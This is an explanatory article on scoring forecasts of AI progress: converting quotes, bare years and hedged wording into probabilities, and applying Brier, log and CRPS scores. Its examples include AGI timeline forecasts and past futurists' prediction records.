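# Scoring AI forecasts made in different forms, at different times and with different information

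## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence come from company heads, academics, professional forecasters and traders on prediction markets. A forecast may be a remark in an interview, a single year, a survey answer, a market price or a statement that holds only if governments don't intervene. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what later happened and giving it a number for accuracy. Meteorologists worked out much of the method, but weather forecasts are easier to score because many forecasters give a percentage chance of rain for the same place and day, and the outcome is known by the next evening. AI forecasts rarely share an event, a form or a date. Comparing the accuracy of researchers and company heads therefore requires putting their forecasts into a common form, and the way this is done can change which group appears more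 accurate.

### Three forecasts of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2026, at least three groups published forecasts of AGI or something close to it.

One of them, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people selected by organizers for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does,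 rather than forecasting AGI's arrival directly. The median expert gave an 80% probability of such agreement and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach named milestones. The Automated Coder arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030. By August, Kokotajlo's median had moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,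 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects median predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Manifold, a play-money prediction market. It shows a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035.

| | Event | Statistic | Issue date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Probability before 2100; median year if it happens | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | About 24 years to the median |
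| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median date for each author | August 16, 2026 | 15 months to 3½ years to the medians |
| AI Digest | "AGI is achieved" | Probability for each of a series of deadlines | June 26, 2026 (last update) | 18 months to almost 20 years |

The issue date is the day a forecast was made, and the horizon is the time from then to the date that the forecast is about. The expert panel may be more skeptical than the others, but the years in the rows (2050, 2029, 2029 or so) don't show this, because they are for different events. A company could have an Automated Coder in its own offices years before anyone sells a system that outperforms nearly all lawyers and accountants at a capped price, and a majority of a panel might take longer still to agree that such a system exists. AI Digest's line "AGI is achieved before 2030" doesn't define AGI, though the platforms' own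 definitions can be quite specific. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies a Metaculus question, requires among other things that the system reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test.

The forecasts were also made at different times, and in 2026 a few months mattered a great deal. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The biggest influence on that forecast was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Neither the expert panel nor the forecasters in AI Digest's June update could have read the report.

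### The forecast record

Before scoring, then, each forecast has to become a record with seven entries. Kokotajlo's August median makes a fairly clean example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Deadline | November 30, 2027 |
| Probability | 50% |
| Issue date | August 16, 2026 |
| Condition, if any | AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
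| Source wording | "Daniel p10 Jan 2027, p50 Nov 2027, p90 Apr 2030" |
| Resolution, with its reason | Open |

Even here the scorer has made a choice, since the source names a month and the record needs a day.

Forecasters fail to define the event they are predicting surprisingly often. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". As Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would count as a miss. The word "timelines" is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things that people may be timing when they use it, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone.

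Some forecasts also leave out the conditions they assume. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nothing slowed AI development down. Its supplementary materials implied the first, while some of the authors were explicitly assuming the second. All its forecasts from August on assume the fastest feasible pace, but the April medians have no agreed condition, so a scorer would have to guess one.

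The record should include a forecast's original wording because a paraphrase can change its meaning. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, correctly quotes the AI Futures Project's November range of 35–65% but then restates it as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." A scorer who had only that sentence might enter 90%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers made a different mistake by comparing the group's old most likely year with a newer median and reporting the difference as a change of mind.

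The final requirement is a resolution, a ruling on whether the event happened by the deadline. It needs a reason that a reader can check. For example, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a hit and cites the 35 points out of 42 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored there in 2025. The ruling also has to be yes or no. Lee notes that when Benaich's report graded its ten predictions from the year before, two came out right, three wrong and five partly right. Its score was therefore either seven or two out of ten, depending on whether the partly right predictions count as hits or misses. The report's own principle is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, which is sensible as long as the grader adopts it before looking at the results.

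A panel vote, like the one in the expert survey, at least makes clear who will judge the outcome, but it also changes the panelists' task to forecasting their colleagues' opinion. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that this kind of question had led to an error in an earlier report on the panel, and the institute revised the report.

### From dates to probabilities

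Two of the three forecasts give dates, but the record needs probabilities. The arrival distribution, a forecaster's probabilities for when a milestone will be reached, connects dates to probabilities. F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives by date t, so the probability for a deadline is the value of F at that deadline. F starts near zero and never falls, and the median is the date at which it passes 50%.

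F may never reach 100%. In February 2025, the forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 but left a 1.7% probability for dates after 2199. This is one reason to be careful with the "expected" year that Manifold displays for its copy of the question. An expected year is a mean, so unlike a median, it depends heavily on how one treats the far tail.

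The expert panel's years are conditional on the event happening before 2100, so their probabilities must be multiplied by the panel's 80% probability that it does. This gives 20% by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and puts the overall median in the late 2050s rather than 2050. The calculation is only roughly right, because it treats the median answers as if one person had given them all. For the end of 2039, the panel's figure is 20%, AI Digest's is 78%, and Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder is above 90%. These figures are all probabilities for the same deadline, but they are still for different events.

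AI Digest's series puts AGI at 80% before 2039 but 78% before 2040. A single forecast can't be consistent with both figures, because the probability that AGI has arrived can't fall as the deadline moves later. The figures probably come from separate questions with different forecasters. A scorer can use each figure alone but should not treat the series as one person's view.

Published forecasts usually give only a few points of F, and filling the gaps can introduce large errors. Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by January 2029 and 90% by January 2050. A straight line between the last two points gives 61% for January 2035, but the AI Futures Project's fuller discussion gives Halstead's figure for that date as 80%.

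The straight line fails because it ignores the hazard, which is the chance that a milestone is reached in the next short period, given that it has not been reached yet. Over n years, the average yearly hazard h between two points of F is

h = 1 − [(1 − F(end)) / (1 − F(start))]^(1/n)

For Halstead's forecast, including a figure of 60% for January 2030, this gives:

| Period | F at start | F at end | Yearly hazard |
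|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 to January 2029 | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| January 2029 to January 2030 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | 60% | 80% | 13% |
| January 2035 to January 2050 | 80% | 90% | 4.5% |

The hazard falls steadily, as it should for someone who thinks that if the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by 2035, something unforeseen is probably blocking it. A straight line spreads the remaining probability evenly over 21 years, which puts far too little of it in the early years.

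Yearly hazards also give the cumulative probability of arrival, which is 1 minus the product of the yearly chances that the milestone does not arrive. Hazards of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive years give 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or just under 50%. If the hazard is h every year, the probability of arrival within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, so 10% a year gives 41% over five years.

### The scores

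With a probability p and an outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), scoring is simple arithmetic. The most common measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the two, averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Take AI Digest's 32% for AGI before 2028. If AGI arrives in time, the score on that question is (0.32 − 1)² = 0.46. If it does not, the score is 0.32² = 0.10. Someone who always says 50% is off by 0.5 every time, whatever happens, and 0.5² is 0.25. That makes 0.25 the mark of a forecaster who knows nothing, but beating it can be a very low bar. If only one event in ten on a list comes true, a person who answers 10% to everything scores 0.09. (Some authors add the squared error for "no" to the one for "yes", which doubles all these figures.)

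The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

With the log score, higher is better and zero is the best possible. The same 32% forecast scores ln(0.32) = −1.14 if AGI arrives before 2028 and ln(0.68) = −0.39 if it does not. The Brier and log scores treat confident errors differently. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% and another 0.1% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets a log score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Which treatment is fairer depends on whether the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters for the purpose, as it probably does for rare catastrophes.

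For a whole arrival distribution there is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It amounts to a Brier score for every possible deadline, added up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − O(t))² dt

where O(t) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028, 90% by the end of 2029 and 100% by the end of 2030, and the milestone arrives late in 2029. In yearly steps the score is 0.2² + 0.5² + (0.9 − 1)² + 0² = 0.30, measured in years. Someone who had named 2028 with complete certainty would score 1.0, which is simply the size of the error. If the milestone has still not arrived on the scoring date, it is a censored milestone: its arrival date is known only to be later. In that case a scorer can add up only the deadlines that have already passed.

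All three are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Plain distance, |p − o|, is not proper. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggerated confidence. A count of hits and misses has a related weakness, because it treats a failed forecast made at 55% the same as one made at 99%. AI Forecast Ledger, for example, had counted one hit among the five forecasts it had settled by September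 2026.

### The order of work

Comparing two groups of forecasters takes five steps, which must be done in order. The first is to convert every forecast into a probability that a defined event happens by a defined date, using a conversion rule the scorer chose before looking at outcomes. The second is to match the information available to each group, so that neither gets credit for having read a report the other could not have seen. The third is to adjust for horizon, because a forecast for next spring is usually easier than one for 2040, even when both were issued on the same date. The fourth is to adjust for differences in the questions, since a group that answered only easy ones will look good on any of the scores above. The fifth is to repeat the comparison with the other defensible options at each step and check whether the same group still comes out ahead.

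## Turning quotes into probabilities

Most public forecasts about AI contain no number, so the scorer has to supply one. Social scientists call this kind of work coding. A coder turns each statement into an entry in a fixed format, following written rules that someone else could apply to the same text.

### Coding a statement

A 2025 remark by Elon Musk shows most of the usual difficulties of turning a quote into a probability. He said of digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", that "It may happen this year" and, failing that, "next year for sure". The quote appears in a yearly collection of AI predictions compiled by jessicata, who writes on the forum LessWrong.

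The coder first establishes the exact words and the date they were spoken, since "this year" is ambiguous without one. Checking the original recording or page is worthwhile because compilers make mistakes. In the same collection, jessicata at first listed a forecast by the research group Forethought under 2035, thinking it predicted a century's worth of progress within ten years of publication. A reader pointed out that Forethought's decade starts only when transformative AI arrives, and jessicata replaced the entry.

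Next, the coder separates the claims from their hedges. Musk made two claims: that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2025 ("may"), and that it would arrive in 2026 if it hadn't already ("for sure"). A condition about the outside world, such as a new law, goes in the record's condition entry instead.

Then the coder writes a question with a yes-or-no answer, which is often the hardest part. Musk must have meant that AI would be better than any human at everything, since a chess program is already better at something, but nobody can test everything. Even a forecast that contains a figure can be ambiguous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. jessicata marked this false, arguing that a raw count of lines is uninteresting, because a simple script can produce any number of them, and that AI's share of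 the code merged at big technology companies was probably below 90%. One reader thought lines of code were a natural measure, but suggested that Amodei meant economically useful code, since the context was jobs. Another linked to an evaluation of Anthropic's own code, which found the claim false there too. These are four different questions, and the coder must choose among them before seeing the data, because choosing afterwards often lets them get whichever answer they prefer. If two readings are equally natural, the coder should enter both.

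Finally, the coder assigns a probability, or a range if the wording supports nothing narrower, and a second coder repeats the process without seeing the first coder's entries or knowing what happened. Knowing the outcome could bias the coding, because "may" looks like a real forecast if the event happened and a throwaway remark if it didn't.

Researchers who study intelligence analysis have tried this on a larger scale. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) proposed inferring probabilities from vaguely worded forecasts so that the usual scoring rules could be applied. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same events on a prediction market inside the intelligence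 community. They asked experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market to read the reports and supply the probabilities. Analysts who had traded on it would have had a price in mind while reading.

Two coders won't agree exactly, so a scorer should publish the average gap between their probabilities and compare the groups separately using each coder's probabilities. If the leading group changes with the coder, the results don't establish a difference between the groups.

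### What the hedges mean

Sherman Kent ran into the problem in 1951, when he sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the board had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility" in an estimate, and a State Department official asked what odds that meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

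Kent and a colleague responded with a table of standard terms:

| Term | Probability | Some accepted equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | Highly likely, virtually certain |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | Likely, we believe |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | Chances a little better (or less) |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely, doubtful |
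| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | |

Kent gave no odds for "possible", "may", "might" and "could" because he wanted analysts to use these words only when they couldn't estimate the odds at all.

Average readings of these expressions are more consistent than the readings of Kent's colleagues were. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) gathered average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mainly of students, medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. "Certain" averaged 95% and "never" 1%. Adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" is 75%, "very likely" is about 88%.

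Individuals can disagree widely about what a term means even when the average is stable. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on other terms. Official definitions don't help much if readers can't see them. In an experiment with the seven standard terms of US intelligence reports, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time, and 66% when the ranges were printed beside the terms.

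The averages are therefore better for coding hundreds of statements than for coding one. A forecaster in jessicata's collection wrote that it was "likely (p=.6)" that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. The forecaster's number gives a Brier score of 0.36, but a coder who had only the word "likely" and used Kent's 75% would have calculated a score of 0.56.

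A coder also cannot assume that "likely" and "unlikely" are equally far from 50%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that "likely" is closer to 50% than "unlikely" is. Kent's table puts "unlikely" closer, so a coder who follows it will make people who say "unlikely" seem less sure than they sound to most readers.

These findings are enough to turn Musk's remark into probabilities. "For sure" can be read as 95%, like "certain", and "may" as anything from 20% to 80%, the range that Kent's colleagues gave. The probability of superintelligence by the end of 2026 is then between 1 − (0.8 × 0.05) = 96% and 1 − (0.2 × 0.05) = 99%, so the reading of "may" changes it by only three percentage points. The probability for the end of 2025 depends entirely on "may". Superintelligence didn't arrive that year, so the Brier score could be anywhere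 from 0.04 to 0.64. A scorer can use the claim about 2026 and should probably drop the one about 2025.

### A forecast with no hedge

Many forecasts have no hedge, such as "AI *will* do X by 2027". Even professional analysts write this way. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) examined 50 probability words in the key judgments of US intelligence estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s, and found that "will" was by far the most common, with over 700 occurrences.

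Taken literally, "will" means 100%, but entering that would let a single miss ruin the speaker's log score. It would also be uncharitable, since readers take even "certain" to mean only 95%, and "will" is often just the future tense. The defensible readings run from about 70% to 99%, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Reading of "will" | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Average for 15 right out of 20 |
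|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

Suppose the last column belongs to an executive who said "will" 20 times. An analyst gave a 70% chance to each of 20 similar events, 14 of which happened, and so scores 0.21. The executive was right more often than the analyst, and has a better score if we read "will" as 70%. But their scores are equal if we read it as 90%, and the executive's is worse if we read it as 99%.

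Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, both at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disagreed over a real case of this kind, a list of 100 technology predictions in *The Year 2000*, published in 1967 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy relies on a 2002 assessment by Richard Albright, which judged about 45% of the predictions accurate. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Muehlhauser took the predictions to express 90–95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks the record clearly shows only that they were overconfident, not that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. If the predictions expressed 90–95% confidence, their Brier score is between 0.45 and 0.50. At 70% it is 0.31. Any reading above 50% gives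 a worse score than answering 50% to everything, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on any such reading, but how overconfident depends on the number chosen.

A reasonable conversion rule is to read "will" as 90%, repeat the comparison at 70% and 99%, and treat every speaker the same way. It's tempting to tailor the number to the person, with 70% for a careful academic and 99% for a boastful founder. But then the coder's opinion of the two people is deciding which of them was more accurate. (What the year in such a statement means is a separate problem.)

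### Hits, partials and misses

Many scorers skip the probabilities and grade each statement as a hit, a partial or a miss. Nathan Benaich's annual review grades its own predictions this way. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for instance because a different company did what was predicted. The report gives a reason for each verdict and advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

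Giving half credit for partial hits can reverse a ranking. The 2018 predictions had 3 hits, 1 partial and 4 misses, while the ten 2025 predictions included 2 hits and 5 partials. The 2018 predictions score higher when only full hits count (38% to 20%), but the 2025 predictions score slightly higher when partials get half credit (45% to 44%).

Grading avoids having to invent a confidence level, but it leaves out information that a Brier score needs. If all 69 forecasts were worded as an unhedged "will", their Brier score would be 0.22 if "will" means 70% and partials count as hits, but 0.51 if it means 99% and partials count as misses. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the record looks slightly better than that or much worse, depending on two choices that the grades leave open.

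The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage attached a confidence level to each of a set of forecasts for 2017, so readers don't have to infer probabilities from the wording. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) ruled seven of the eleven scorable forecasts true and reported a Brier score of 0.22. Deciding which forecasts had come true still took judgment, and Brundage asked outside experts for help with some of them. Three of the seven true forecasts were about AI scores on Atari video games. Brundage noted that all three would have been false if he had counted only results that used as much computing power as earlier work. Ruling them false would have raised the Brier score to about 0.3.

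The grader's strictness makes an even bigger difference. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". The engineer Dan Luu checked the predictions that an article had cited to support this claim and counted 4 correct out of the 59 that could be rated, or 7%. The programmer Steve Yegge's nine predictions from 2004 scored 50% when Luu graded them as written, and seven or eight out of nine when they only had to get the direction right. Percentages from different graders are therefore nearly worthless for comparing forecasters, and so are percentages that forecasters calculate for themselves.

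### Hit rates and difficulty

Even with a single grader, a hit rate depends on both the forecaster's skill and the events they chose to predict. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 bets, but Luu points out that he mostly takes the safe side of other people's rash bets, once at odds of 1 to 100. State of AI Report mostly predicts events that seldom happen in a given year, such as the collapse of a specific acquisition. It notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

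Suppose one forecaster predicts ten events that any informed person would have put at 95%, and nine happen. Another predicts ten that informed people would have put at 10%, and four happen. The first forecaster's hit rate is more than twice the second's, but it is slightly lower than an informed person would expect, while the second's is far higher.

Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to take difficulty into account in a study that Karnofsky commissioned. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reports the results for the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction, pulled out the predictions, and had contractors help grade them as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The graders also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend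 to go on). Karnofsky gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, leaving out the ambiguous cases and near misses:

| Share correct | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| Technology only | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
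| Technology, difficulty 4 or 5, definite date | 83% (5 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | 0% (0 of 1) |

Asimov and Clarke alternate in first place from row to row, and Heinlein is last in every row. Some of Heinlein's successes came from easy predictions. When Karnofsky rated difficulty, he found many of Heinlein's correct predictions obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel.

These ratings are much better than nothing, but they are guesses about what people considered obvious half a century earlier. Arb also didn't code how confident the writers were, so the study can't show whether they knew which of their predictions were unlikely to come true. Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so some of those scored as wrong may only have been early.

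### Automated coding

Arb's study took around eight person-weeks. Language models can now do this kind of reading with far less human effort, but there is little evidence yet on how well their grades agree with those of careful people.

Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organization Sage ran the most direct test, described in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 model an Asimov newspaper article and asked it to extract and grade the predictions about technology. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb had. The number of predictions it extracted varied between runs, from 12 to 17.

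Seven out of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders who choose among three grades will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both graders used the three grades equally often, they would agree by chance one third of the time, and kappa would be (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Spicer had adjusted the prompt to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so agreement on a new article might be lower.

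Later projects have been much larger, but didn't report agreement with human graders. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, used ChatGPT 5.1 to grade what commenters on a technology forum had said in December 2015. The project, *HN Time Capsule* (2025), took 930 model calls and cost about $60. Its *Hall of Fame* (2025) ranks commenters by average grade. Some of the comments with top grades are sound technical opinions, such as that the programming language Go needed generics. Such opinions are hard to compare with forecasts that have a deadline.

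In June 2026, AI agents read 145 of Yegge's essays, extracted 716 claims about the future and graded them all. Other agents then tried to refute the strongest candidates. *Predictions* (2026) shows about two dozen of the claims, chosen partly for being quotable, and warns that they can't be read as a hit rate. It also warns that an AI grader is weakest at judging what was not obvious at the time, which is the judgment needed to measure difficulty.

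All these models had access to the outcomes when they graded the forecasts. This is fairly easy to avoid for recent forecasts. A model with no web access and training data that end before the deadline can assign the probability without access to the outcome. A newer model or a person can then decide how the forecast resolved.

### Leaving vague statements out

Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate even for fairly explicit predictions like Asimov's, and prefers subjective grades. Luu goes further and declines to grade many vague statements. Arb marked as right a prediction that computers "may well" be used to the fullest to foster creativity, which Luu regards as unfalsifiable. Arb also marked as right a series of questions about computers in professional sports. The reason to leave such statements out is that any number a coder assigns to them is the coder's own forecast, so scoring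 it doesn't measure the speaker's accuracy.

But leaving out vague forecasts also distorts the comparison, because some people are vaguer than others. Luu didn't score the memos that Microsoft's leaders wrote in the 1990s, which gave no clear dates, despite finding their vision of the future uncannily accurate. The executives therefore got no credit, though they arguably deserved some. Luu also gave the futurist Alvin Toffler no percentage, despite finding that he tended to declare trends important just as they were about to stop, so Toffler avoided a bad score. Public figures who know that scorers skip vague remarks can avoid being marked wrong by staying vague.

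The same selection affects collections of AI forecasts. jessicata, who prefers to collect specific, near-term predictions, found that those about 2025 mostly overestimated AI progress. But jessicata acknowledges that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. The finding is therefore better evidence about these people than about forecasters in general.

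A scorer who omits statements should publish how many were omitted for each person and why, then calculate the hit rate twice, counting all the omitted statements first as misses and then as hits. Restoring the ambiguous cases and near misses this way gives hit rates for all predictions of 35% to 56% for Asimov, 40% to 54% for Clarke, and 28% to 39% for Heinlein. The ranges for Asimov and Clarke overlap too much to rank the two, but Heinlein's highest possible rate is just below Clarke's lowest.

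## Turning a single date into a probability

Many AI forecasts consist of a year and little else. Scorers have to work out what the year means before they can judge how confident the speaker was. "AGI in 2030" could mean that 2030 is the most likely year, that AGI is as likely to arrive before 2030 as after it, that it will almost certainly exist by then, or only that 2030 is conceivable.

### What the year might mean

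Each meaning corresponds to a different point on the arrival distribution. Besides the median, the year could be the mode, the date when arrival is most likely and F rises fastest, or the mean, the average of the possible dates weighted by their probabilities. A deadline is a date by which the speaker is nearly sure the milestone will have arrived, such as when F reaches 90%. A merely plausible date is an early one that the speaker won't rule out, such as when F reaches 10%.

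On a symmetrical bell curve, the mode, median and mean coincide. Forecasts of AI milestones are usually lopsided, because a milestone can't arrive before the issue date but can easily take decades longer than expected. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If m is the median wait and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

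mode = m × e^(−σ²)

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

Suppose that on January 1, 2026 a forecaster has a median wait of eight years and a σ of 0.9.

| Meaning of the date | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible date | Mid-2028 | 10% |
| Mode | Mid-2029 | 18% |
| Median | Start of 2034 | 50% |
| Mean | Start of 2038 | 67% |
| Deadline | Spring 2051 | 90% |

The same beliefs produce dates almost 23 years apart. Even the most likely calendar year, 2029, has only an 8% chance of being right. A scorer who has only the date doesn't know what probability to enter for it, which could be anything from 10% to 90%. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the Brier score could be anything from 0.01 to 0.81.

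Journalists often rank dates without asking what they mean. Fortune (2025) described Google's statement that AGI was "plausible" by 2030 as a slightly longer timeline than those of people at other leading labs. One of them, Dario Amodei, expected AI to surpass people at almost everything in two to three years. But a company that thinks AGI plausible by 2030 might have a median of 2030, 2035 or 2050. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave March 2028 as an "internal goal" for an automated AI researcher and added "We may totally fail at this goal", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. That date is a target, so a scorer shouldn't enter it as a forecast.

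*Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) developed tests for forecasts made by people who weren't told which statistic to report, and applied them to survey answers. The answers made sense as modes but not as means or medians, which suggests that people were naming the outcome they thought most likely. However, the answers of younger people with below-median incomes fitted no measure, while those of people with high incomes fitted many. These people weren't forecasting AI, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a bare year is a median just because a median is convenient to score.

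A sensible conversion rule depends on the forecast's wording. "By 2030" suggests a deadline, "could be as early as 2030" suggests a plausible date, and "most likely 2030" suggests a mode. For a plain "in 2030", the scorer can treat 2030 as the median in the main analysis, then repeat the comparison treating it as the mode.

### Two readings of the same predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had to solve this problem for a whole collection of forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave some kind of date for it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, reduced each of the 95 to a single "median" date for human-level AI. Armstrong did the coding himself, using these rules:

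| What the source gave | Date entered |
|---|---|
| A range | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50% likelihood | That year |
| The opinions of several experts | The median expert's year |
| A date for some sort of AI, including AI below or above human level | That date, uncorrected |
| "Within thirty years", "during this century" | A judgment call after reading extracts |

Most of these rules are easy for another person to apply, but they don't reliably produce medians. The midpoint of a range is the median only if the distribution is symmetrical. In the example above, the midpoint between the 10% and 90% dates is in late 2039, almost six years after the true median. Treating a stated date as the median can also be wrong. Ray Kurzweil wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test "by 2029", and someone who says that may well think 2029 is a safe bet and have an earlier median.

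The judgment calls matter most for long horizons. A 2010 forecast of "within thirty years" could be coded as 2025, the midpoint of the range, or as 2040, its end. Armstrong published the data with and without his own estimates, and invited readers to decide on their criteria and then code the version without them.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, recoded the predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, replacing the single date with two bounds. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to have arrived. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year by which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to have arrived. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both.

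AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. After adding some missing predictions, it had 65.

| | Armstrong's date, 95 predictions | Armstrong's date, 65 predictions | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the predictions | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
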